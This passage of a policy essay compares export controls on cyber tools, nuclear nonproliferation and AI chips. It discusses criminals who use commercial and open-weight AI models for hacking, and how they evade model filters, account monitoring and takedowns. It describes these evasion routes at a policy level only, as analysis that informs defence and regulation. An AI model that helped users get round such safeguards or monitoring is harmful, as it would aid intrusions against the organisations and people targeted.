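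The United States reopened the negotiations instead and brought security specialists into its delegation. In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the control on technical knowledge. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. In cyber incident response, organisations exchange the information they need to deal with an attack. The members also narrowed the control on products to those that generate, deliver, or command and control intrusion software.

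The United States finally adopted the controls in an October 2021 rule, which took effect in March 2022. The rule allowed most cybersecurity exports without a licence application. Sales to government customers in countries such as China and Russia still required a licence, as did any sale where the exporter had reason to know that the customer would break into systems without their owners' consent.

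The eight years of argument show that governments can reduce a rule's burden on cooperative researchers without abandoning the rule. That required them to describe researchers' work, which they had failed to do in 2013, and to limit the rule by customer and purpose as well as technique.

### Lost research and continued sales

The evidence of a chilling effect consists of a few cases. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because its lawyers could not easily work out how Japan's version of the controls applied to the exploits contestants would hand over. The contest returned to Tokyo the next year under a different sponsor. In Britain, a student named Grant Willcox left exploits out of the published version of his dissertation, citing both the Wassenaar controls and his university's ethics rules. Nobody has measured the loss of security research the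 way Casman's team measured anthrax research. The loudest complaints were forecasts about an American draft that never became law.

The effect on spyware companies is easier to trace. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of the Milan spyware company Hacking Team, which then had to seek approval for each sale outside the European Union. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, which was already insolvent, with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Export law can therefore damage a company that has an office, a bank account and managers the police can arrest.

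But there is no sign that total sales fell. Between 2011 and 2023, at least 74 governments bought spyware or tools for extracting data from devices, according to a count by Steven Feldstein and Brian Kot of the Carnegie Endowment. The count has no earlier baseline, and sales might have grown faster without the export controls. The effect of licensing also depends on which sales a government wants to allow. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but applies similar controls. Its defence ministry approved exports by NSO Group, and researchers later found the company's Pegasus spyware on the phones of journalists and activists in several countries.

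The licensing rules had little effect on criminals, because criminals do not apply for licences and the exemption for published software let anyone download free hacking tools.

Some of the criminals' best tools came from secret state research. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits that experts attribute to the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed only a month earlier. In May, North Korean hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. Criminals later used it to spread other malware. Limits on university or company research would not have prevented this, because the tool came from a state programme exempt from such limits.

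### Where criminals get their AI

The most widely discussed AI hacking tool of 2026 is ARTEX, open-source penetration-testing software released in July. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), attackers adopted it within weeks. The operator of such a tool sets a goal, and the software breaks it into steps, runs other programs, reads the results and decides what to do next. It can attack many targets at once. In the attacks documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the work.

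Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It said attackers combine tools like ARTEX with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These resellers sell unauthorised access to a company's model through its API, the connection that customers' software uses to reach the model. The agency added that the weaknesses under attack were not new, and that the tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but gave a typical attacker no new ability. The tools were also noisy and easy to detect, though later ones may not be.

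On 5 December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of campaigns since at least October against several critical sectors worldwide, including government and law enforcement. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI in general.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) noted that the FBI announced no arrests and did not identify the attackers. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents in the United States, but it gave no total and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. The two agencies agree on the direction of the trend, but their statements cannot show how large it is.

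Criminals get some of their hacking capability from commercial models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The research firm OALABS, which obtained his files, found that he was not very skilled and that the models supplied much of the expertise he lacked. Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems flagged ten violations of their usage policies in more than 1,000 sessions.

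Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users included criminals, suspected state-sponsored groups and commercial spyware vendors, which the Wassenaar controls were meant to restrain. They used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which concerned copying a model rather than hacking, involved its more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models. That may mean tighter safeguards worked, or that fewer people had used those models for long. Anthropic chose notable cases and can observe only its own service, so the cases cannot show what share of criminals use commercial models.

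Open-weight models are the other main source. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared them with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, on 70 short hacking tasks. The table lists the pairs of models matched in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, with the average cost of the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Gap between releases | Cost per task, open-weight | Cost per task, closed |
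|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 | $12.50 |

AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Overall, AISI put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

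The gap may be wider for the most difficult work. AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large improvement that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed in April. Later in July, British and American officials published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). But Uren points out that ordinary hacking no longer requires the best models, and that the man in Ethiopia could now do the same with a model on his own computer.

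There is little sign that criminals train capable models themselves. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two chatbots that criminals were selling under the name WormGPT. One ran on xAI's commercial model Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Criminals can make money with models that others paid to develop, so they have little reason to spend millions training worse ones of their own.

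### After publication

The developer of ARTEX removed it from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, on 8 October after reports of abuse. An English translation appeared there the same day, and by 24 November users had copied that version more than 6,900 times.

The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that the security company Intezer searched scans of the internet for the control pages that ARTEX operators leave publicly visible, and found 8,427 between June and late November. Of these, 90% first appeared after the developer took down the original ARTEX. The number of new pages rose from fewer than 10 a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

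These figures include many pages that belong to researchers and professional testers, and they count an operator who moves to another server twice, so they don't measure the number of criminals. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported a much smaller figure in early November, 1,465 computers running exposed copies. The removal may not have caused the increase, because news of the attacks had made ARTEX famous at about the same time. But the figures do show that removing the original did not stop the spread.

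An open-weight model is just as hard to recall. A company that runs a closed model can watch how customers use it, improve its safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model. AISI points out that a developer who publishes a model's parameters permanently loses these options. Users can remove the safeguards, pass copies to others and run the model on private computers without monitoring.

This also affects tools such as ARTEX, which need a language model to direct them. A company that controls the model can cut off an attacker it detects, but an attacker running an open-weight model doesn't depend on a service that can be cut off. A published model can also become more useful to criminals when somebody writes better software to direct it. But defenders also repair old flaws, and a rule can still affect future models even if it cannot recall those already published.

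### Which rules affect criminals

In the formula from the worked example, *σ* (the share of covert work that rests on open research) is close to 1 for most criminals who use AI. The term for their own research is therefore close to zero, and penalties for unlawful research lose most of their effect. These penalties can't deter a gang that does no AI research, and someone already risking prison for extortion is unlikely to worry about a fine for unlicensed training.

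Rules on the companies that train and release models can affect criminals more, though only after a delay. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed ones, partly because laboratories learn from or copy one another. If every leading developer slowed down today, criminals would keep benefiting from recent advances for about half a year. After that, the models available to them would improve more slowly than they otherwise would have.

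A rule on publishing models would work more directly, but the delay it creates lasts only until the first capable developer publishes. Suppose a closed model acquires a dangerous ability in January and an open-weight model would match it in June. Defenders then have five months to prepare. If a rule makes all developers wait another year, defenders get 17 months. If one capable developer is not bound by the rule and publishes in August, they get only seven. Criminals who can buy resold access to the closed model do not have to wait at all, unless its owner detects them.

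This example supports the asymmetry argument against a purely American rule. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so such a rule would restrain few of the models that criminals most want to download. A rule that China enforced could restrain many of them, contrary to the usual assumption that a rule would bind only Western developers.

Moonshot, a Chinese company, has already shown some restraint. It announced in October that it had removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its next open-weight model. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The reduction is modest, and the restricted model still scored higher than its predecessor. But because the change affects what the model knows,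 it should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse requests.

The same month, the Chinese government proposed banning exports of 14 technologies. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) lists among them AI that generates and mutates malicious code. The draft would also restrict exports of AI tools that help find vulnerabilities. Defenders use such tools to find flaws before attackers do, so China may face the problem that Wassenaar members took until 2017 to fix.

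Police can also disrupt the services criminals depend on. Uren reviews Operation Endgame, an international campaign that has seized servers and shut down networks of infected computers since 2024. Several of the services it disrupted returned within three to six months, but their customers had to spend time and money on replacements, and criminals became more suspicious of one another. Uren concludes that police must keep repeating such operations.

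He is more pessimistic about AI and calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He would put the effort into securing government and company systems. The NCSC's evidence supports that priority, since it found that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. But better defences take time to install, and delaying the release of the next model can provide some of that time. A release rule, like a police operation, has not failed just because its effect is temporary.

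States also use these tools. Microsoft reported that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX to try to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. In several attacks the group went from choosing an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to a group based in China that targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine. Such groups could probably build their own tools, but they used a free one, so what others publish can save even a well-funded state programme some work.

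### The cost to defenders

AI companies filter requests to closed models to try to keep criminals from using them, but a request to find and test a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a thief or the system's owner. Uren argues that nobody can reliably tell the two requests apart without knowing who is asking and why. A filter strict enough to stop most criminals will therefore refuse many honest researchers.

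Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 people ask a model for help with hacking tasks and 100 of them are criminals. A filter that refuses 90% of the criminals and only 5% of everyone else would refuse 90 criminals and 495 honest users. About 85% of the people it refused would be honest.

When a closed model's filter blocks a criminal or a researcher, either can turn to an open-weight model a few months behind the closed one, so the gap between the two models limits how much good or harm the filter can do. But the researcher may have fewer options, because an employer or client may forbid software from certain countries or models without a support contract. There are no good public figures on how many researchers filters turn away or how much work those researchers lose.

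In September, the NCSC's David Chismon argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A criminal loses little when an attack fails, but a defensive system that makes a mistake may shut down the business it is protecting. Filters that refuse defenders' requests add to this disadvantage.

One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish researchers who act in good faith. In May 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main American hacking law, though companies can still sue. Portugal went further in December 2025 with a law under which such research is not a crime if it meets conditions such as prompt reporting of any flaw found. In 2024 the AI researcher Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI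 companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and not to suspend their accounts.

Safe harbours can reduce the chilling effect because researchers know in advance which work will not lead to prosecution. They offer criminals little protection, since someone who steals data does not meet the conditions. But a promise not to prosecute cannot help a researcher when a model's filter blocks their question.

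Vetted access addresses that problem by checking the user instead of the request. Since February 2026, OpenAI has let security specialists who verify their identity use its models with fewer restrictions. According to ICAEW, the British accountants' institute, OpenAI has also given organisations, including British banks, access to a specialist model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations, many of which maintain widely used software, so that they could fix flaws before others found them.

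In the invented example, suppose 9,000 of the 9,900 honest users pass an identity check and the filter no longer applies to them. The filter then refuses 45 honest users instead of 495. If no criminal passes the check, the filter still stops 90 of them. But a criminal who buys or steals a verified account gets a model with fewer restrictions than before, so the scheme depends on companies noticing when an account changes hands or is used differently.

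People without a known employer are the least likely to pass vetting, including students, independent researchers and volunteers who maintain free software. Some of them find serious flaws, and banks with access to the restricted model may run the software they maintain. OpenAI's Daybreak programme helps find and repair flaws in open-source software, which protects some of these projects even if their maintainers never use the model. Vetting also cannot exclude a trusted employee who decides to misuse the access, a problem shared by laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

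## Nuclear weapons and covert programmes

Critics of the asymmetry argument often cite nuclear weapons, because rules slowed several states that tried to build them in secret. A state that wants a bomb must first make enriched uranium or plutonium in large plants that leave traces, whereas a criminal can download hacking software. Physicists had tried to restrict the relevant knowledge before governments controlled these materials.

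### Silence in the journals

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found the first clear evidence that neutrons can split uranium atoms, a process physicists named fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split atom released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms in a chain reaction powerful enough for a bomb. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's laboratory in Paris to withhold any results on the release of neutrons, because Germany might use them. The laboratory published its results in March and April. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who had detected the same neutrons at Columbia University and withheld their papers, then published too. One laboratory's refusal had ended the attempt at secrecy, as the asymmetry argument would predict.

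Szilard had more success after the war began. In 1940 he persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that pure graphite absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a good material for a reactor. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to delay publication if their results might help an enemy. No law required this, but papers on fission soon almost disappeared from American journals.

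The silence may have hindered Germany. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German project relied on heavy water instead, most of it from one Norwegian plant that the Allies sabotaged and bombed. Publishing Fermi's figure might have exposed Bothe's error, although some historians think that German officials rejected purer graphite mainly because of its cost. The secrecy reduced spillover and did little harm to American work, since the physicists continued to share results privately.

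But the sudden censorship of fission research also suggested its purpose. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, searched a university library for reactions to a fission discovery he had helped make. He found none, and noticed that the leading American physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He inferred that the United States had a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin in April. Soviet spies had already sent warnings from Britain, and historians disagree about how much Flerov's letter influenced the decision to resume uranium research that autumn.

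### Born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made wartime secrecy permanent law. It created the category "restricted data", which covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of material for them and the use of that material to generate power. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified without any official deciding to classify it. The government interprets this to include information that a private citizen works out from public sources.

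The law came too late to protect the first bomb design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in August 1949, was close to a copy. The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spies. He also stresses that a shortage of uranium, which stolen designs could not relieve, set the pace of the project.

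Britain had helped to develop the American bomb, but the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended most of the cooperation. British scientists had to repeat much of the work and did not test a weapon until October 1952, three years after the first Soviet test. The act's secrecy rule therefore held back an ally that kept to it, while the Soviet Union had already obtained much of the same information by espionage.

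In March 1979 the US government invoked the born-secret rule to obtain a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and had used public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and no appeals court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional. The order delayed the article by about six months, but secrecy could not protect a design that an outsider was able to reconstruct. Building the bomb would still have required material that Morland's readers could not get.

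### Why the material is a chokepoint

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two kinds of atom, which are chemically alike but differ in weight by about 1%. A uranium bomb depends on the lighter kind, uranium-235, which makes up only about 7 atoms in every 1,000. Enrichment removes the heavier atoms. Most modern plants do this by spinning uranium gas very fast in centrifuges. Each centrifuge separates the two kinds only slightly, so a plant links hundreds or thousands of centrifuges together.

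The table shows what an ideal plant, one that lost none of the lighter atoms, would have to remove from 1,000 atoms of natural uranium.

| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Heavier atoms removed | Heavier atoms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 0 | 993 |
| 4% | Power station fuel | 825 | 168 |
| 20% | Some research reactors | 965 | 28 |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched stock | 988 | 5 |
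| 90% | Weapons | 992 | 1 |

Inspectors worry long before uranium is enriched to 90% because nearly all the work is done by 60%, and a small plant can do the rest. This estimate comes from counting atoms, which is only a rough guide to effort.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a state has to make it by leaving uranium in a reactor. It then extracts the plutonium by reprocessing, which means dissolving the intensely radioactive fuel behind thick shielding. Reactors give off heat that satellites can detect, and reprocessing releases the gas krypton-85. Enrichment plants are harder to spot from outside, especially centrifuge plants, which use far less space and electricity than earlier types. But they shed microscopic particles, which inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth and test to learn how highly the uranium was enriched. Inspectors also compare the nuclear material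 a state declares with what they measure.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that few states have been able to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel on an industrial scale. They also argue that nuclear controls benefit from a sharp line between peaceful and military work, since a country can run power reactors without reprocessing or making bomb-grade uranium. The line is less sharp than they suggest, because France reprocesses fuel for its power stations and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. Klyman and Piliero consider advanced chips the nearest equivalent for AI.

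The need for fissile material also limits criminals. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in Tokyo, bought a sheep station in Western Australia in 1993 and prospected for uranium there, but it never came close to enriching any. Terrorists are more likely to steal material that a state has made, so guarding existing stocks matters as much as detecting new plants.

Controls on weapons material reduce a covert programme's own work (*e* in the worked example) but need not reduce cooperative output (*r*) much, because most physicists never handle such material.

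### Forecasts and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1961 the United Nations General Assembly called for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* says most observers then expected the number of nuclear states to soar. President Kennedy said in 1963 that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have the bomb in the 1970s. Four countries had it at the time, and nine have it today, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea joined the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain and France.

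The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so their weapons programmes did not violate it. South Africa built six bombs while outside the treaty, then dismantled them and joined in 1991.

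Kennedy was warning of a danger, so his figures are a poor baseline for measuring the treaty's success. But dozens of states now have the money and skill to build a bomb, and very few have done so.

### How four states hid their work

Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran worked in secret on nuclear weapons, or on the means to make them, while they belonged to the treaty. Historians still dispute some of the starting dates, so the periods in the table are approximate.

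| State and hidden work | Time hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq: enrichment and bomb design | 10 years, 1981 to 1991 | Defeat in the Gulf War, then a defector and intrusive inspections |
| North Korea: plutonium | 3 years, 1989 to 1992 | Inspectors' samples, supported by satellite images |
| North Korea: enrichment | At least 5 years, to 2002 | Intelligence about its purchases |
| Iran: enrichment | 17 years, 1985 to 2002 | An exile group's announcement; inspectors confirmed it in 2003 |
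| Libya: enrichment | 8 years, 1995 to 2003 | Intelligence on its supplier, a seized cargo and its own decision to confess |

Iraq was the most embarrassing case for the inspectors. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA inspection. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who interviewed Iraqi scientists, argues that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret programme. For the next decade inspectors regularly visited the declared buildings at Iraq's main nuclear site while scientists did forbidden work elsewhere on the site.

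Iraq's choice of technology shows how controls can slow a state without stopping it. Iraq tried to enrich uranium with electromagnetic separators, an inefficient method that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War and then declassified. The published descriptions helped Iraqi engineers, and exporters were not watching for the parts. But by 1991 the machines had produced only small amounts of weakly enriched uranium. CSIS reports that, in experts' view, Iraq might have been less than a year from its first test. It could have moved that fast only by seizing the highly enriched fuel that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for its research reactors, which inspectors were already counting.

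In North Korea, inspectors found the first evidence. The government said in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once. Plutonium decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists could estimate from samples when North Korea had separated it. The samples pointed to several separations over about three years. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites. It later agreed to freeze its plutonium work but secretly pursued enrichment. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

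CSIS notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea is nearly an exception, since American intelligence thought it might have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs before it left the treaty. The other three covert programmes produced no bomb. Secrecy probably slowed them, because a state that hides its purchases must use middlemen and cannot easily ask foreign engineers for help. Iran had been working in secret for about 17 years when IAEA officials visited its pilot plant in February 2003, and it had assembled only some 160 centrifuges there.

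The table is less encouraging about detection, since routine inspections were the main source of exposure in only one of the five cases. Until 1991 the IAEA concentrated on whether a state's declaration was correct. It then began the harder task of checking whether the declaration was also complete. An additional protocol, approved in 1997, gives inspectors more information and wider access, and 133 countries had concluded one by early 2021. Even so, as CSIS acknowledges, the agency largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007.

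Inspections can still help when someone else provides the first clue. In Iran, the agency took samples, demanded explanations and published the discrepancies it found, which gave governments a basis for sanctions. It also oversaw the dismantling of the Iraqi and Libyan programmes.

### A. Q. Khan's network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed how a private supplier could weaken the chokepoint. In the 1970s he worked for a Dutch firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, a lawful British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took designs and lists of suppliers back to Pakistan, where he ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's bombs. Pakistan had not joined the treaty, but its programme depended on work that treaty members had done for civilian purposes.

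From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They ordered parts from workshops in several countries, including a factory in Malaysia whose owners said they did not know what the parts were for. Many of the parts were shipped through Dubai. Libya also received designs for a bomb. Buying from the network saved its customers years of their own research.

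In October 2003 American and British officials had the ship *BBC China* diverted to Italy, where searchers found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya, already in secret talks with the two countries, renounced its programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day, and the government maintained that he had acted without its authority. Many outside analysts doubt that, particularly because North Korea had supplied Pakistan with missile technology.

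Khan's network operated for more than fifteen years, which is strong evidence that determined people can get around export controls. Klyman and Piliero say that moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across borders is relatively easy to notice, but the network avoided much of this scrutiny by splitting its orders into parts with innocent uses. Buyers still needed skilled engineers. When inspectors reached Libya, many of its components were still in packing crates, and it had not enriched any uranium to weapons grade. North Korea was the only customer that went on to build a bomb, and it already had a plutonium programme.

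### Whether the treaty caused the restraint

States that join the NPT seek nuclear weapons less often than states that stay out, but that alone does not show that the treaty restrains them. Suppose 80 countries do not want the bomb and 20 do. All 80 join, along with 5 of the 20, and all 20 pursue the bomb whether or not they have joined. About 6% of members (5 of 85) then seek nuclear weapons, compared with every non-member, even though the treaty has not changed any country's behaviour.

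A companion essay, CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, reviews attempts to get around this problem. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In the most advanced study, published in 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu treated each country in each year as a separate case. They used other information about the countries to estimate how likely each was to join, then compared members with similar non-members. They put the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members, so the treaty appeared to cut it by more than 80%.

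The comparison works only if it accounts for everything that affects both joining the treaty and wanting a bomb. A government's private intentions affect both, but researchers can't observe them, and a state that wants the bomb has good reason to hide it. Leaders can also change their minds, or a new government may regret its predecessor's promise. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result, which makes the result more credible but doesn't rule out such differences.

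Secret programmes also distort the data. Scholars often disagree about when a programme began or ended, and with so few cases, reclassifying one or two can change a result. Treaty members have more reason than non-members to conceal their work, so historians may have missed more of their programmes. That would make the treaty look more effective than it was.

Alliances may also explain the restraint. The United States promised to defend South Korea and Taiwan and pressed both to stop weapons work. It pressed Taiwan after a senior scientist working for the CIA revealed the programme. This pressure might have succeeded without a treaty, although inspections made the pressure easier to justify. CSIS leans towards thinking the treaty helped, but concludes that statistics may never settle the question. The histories of Iraq and Libya provide non-statistical evidence against the no-effect claim,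 because they show how hard it was to make bomb material.

### The states that kept their weapons

The treaty openly treats its members unequally. The Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* describes a two-tier bargain between the five recognised nuclear-weapon states and everyone else. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China had all tested a weapon before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep their arsenals while they negotiate towards disarmament. It sets no deadline, and more than half a century later all five still have nuclear weapons. They do not have to admit inspectors to their weapons laboratories, so in the terms used for AI rules, those laboratories are exempt programmes.

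The burden of inspection falls mostly on states without the bomb. In the 1980s the IAEA did most of its inspecting in Canada, Japan and Western Europe, because they had large civilian nuclear industries, while Iraq received only occasional visits. Operators have to keep detailed accounts, accept cameras and seals, and host inspectors, even if nobody suspects them of anything. Many research reactors have also switched to less enriched fuel to reduce the risk of theft. The treaty therefore does burden those who obey it, though most of these duties affect the handling of material more than research in physics.

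Most states have stayed in the treaty despite this inequality, perhaps because they value civilian technology, fear a nuclear-armed neighbour or expect punishment if they withdraw. But the inequality gives a government that wants nuclear weapons an argument to use at home, especially if a rival outside the treaty already has them.

### Iran since the bombing of 2025

Iran is now the hardest test of the inspection system. It told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day. On 13 June, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States later joined. The visit never took place. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November 2026 in which the agency admits it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains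 nuclear material.

The UN nuclear agency last calculated Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium at 440.9 kg, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, while stressing that Iran does not have such a weapon. Inspectors normally check this material every month but have been unable to since the attack. The stock is far easier to move and hide than the plants that produced it, and a small undeclared plant could finish the enrichment. Bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three plants Iran was known to be running, but it also caused inspectors to lose much of their knowledge of what those plants had made.

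The IAEA (2025) reported in November 2025 that its staff had resumed inspections at many Iranian facilities the attack had not hit. A new American and Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. In June, ABC News' *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's sites* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspectors to visit enrichment sites under an interim agreement between the United States and Iran. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reported that by mid-November inspectors had still not returned to the sites bombed in 2025, and that the only inspections of the latest quarter had been at the Bushehr power station.

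The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling". Iran replies that it cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also worries that others will exploit information about its programme, and has complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for such information. A state can use that fear as an excuse to conceal weapons work, but the fear is not absurd after two bombing campaigns. States have less reason to cooperate with inspectors if they expect the findings to help an attacker choose targets.

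Enforcement is also limited. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. But China and Russia can veto sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Iran may also leave the treaty, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported the discussion in parliament on 13 November. Ten days later, an Iranian MP said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the country's leaders, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

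## Export controls on AI chips

Nuclear controls slowed some states that were secretly breaking the rules, because a bomb requires material that few countries can make. In October 2022 the United States began applying the same idea to AI by restricting sales to China of the chips used to train large models. China does not enforce these restrictions, and traders there can legally sell restricted chips, so the controls work only if suppliers elsewhere refuse to deliver them. The controls therefore test whether limiting access to a scarce input can slow developers who feel no duty to obey the rule.

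### Why so few companies can make the chips

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the chips that AI developers buy, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon called wafers. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use it. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength about 14 times as long. They can make comparable chips only by printing some layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

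An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside it that deliver data fast enough to keep it busy. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) ranks chipmaking among the most complex industrial processes ever developed and notes that new methods have taken decades to mature. A government trying to limit the supply of new chips therefore has only a handful of factories to watch. Barnett expects chips already sold to be much harder to track. Unlike plutonium, a chip gives off no radiation, and Nvidia sells its chips by the million for ordinary commercial use.

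### How the controls changed

The first rule required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as its A100 but exchanged data more slowly, and sold it legally in China for about a year. The table shows the main changes since then, several of them taken from the timelines in Freethink's *Governing AGI* and ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

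| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and some chipmaking tools sold to China |
| January 2023 | The Netherlands and Japan agree to restrict chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | New limits cover the A800; controls extend to Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory and more tools |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China; the government relents in July |
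| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the faster H200 |
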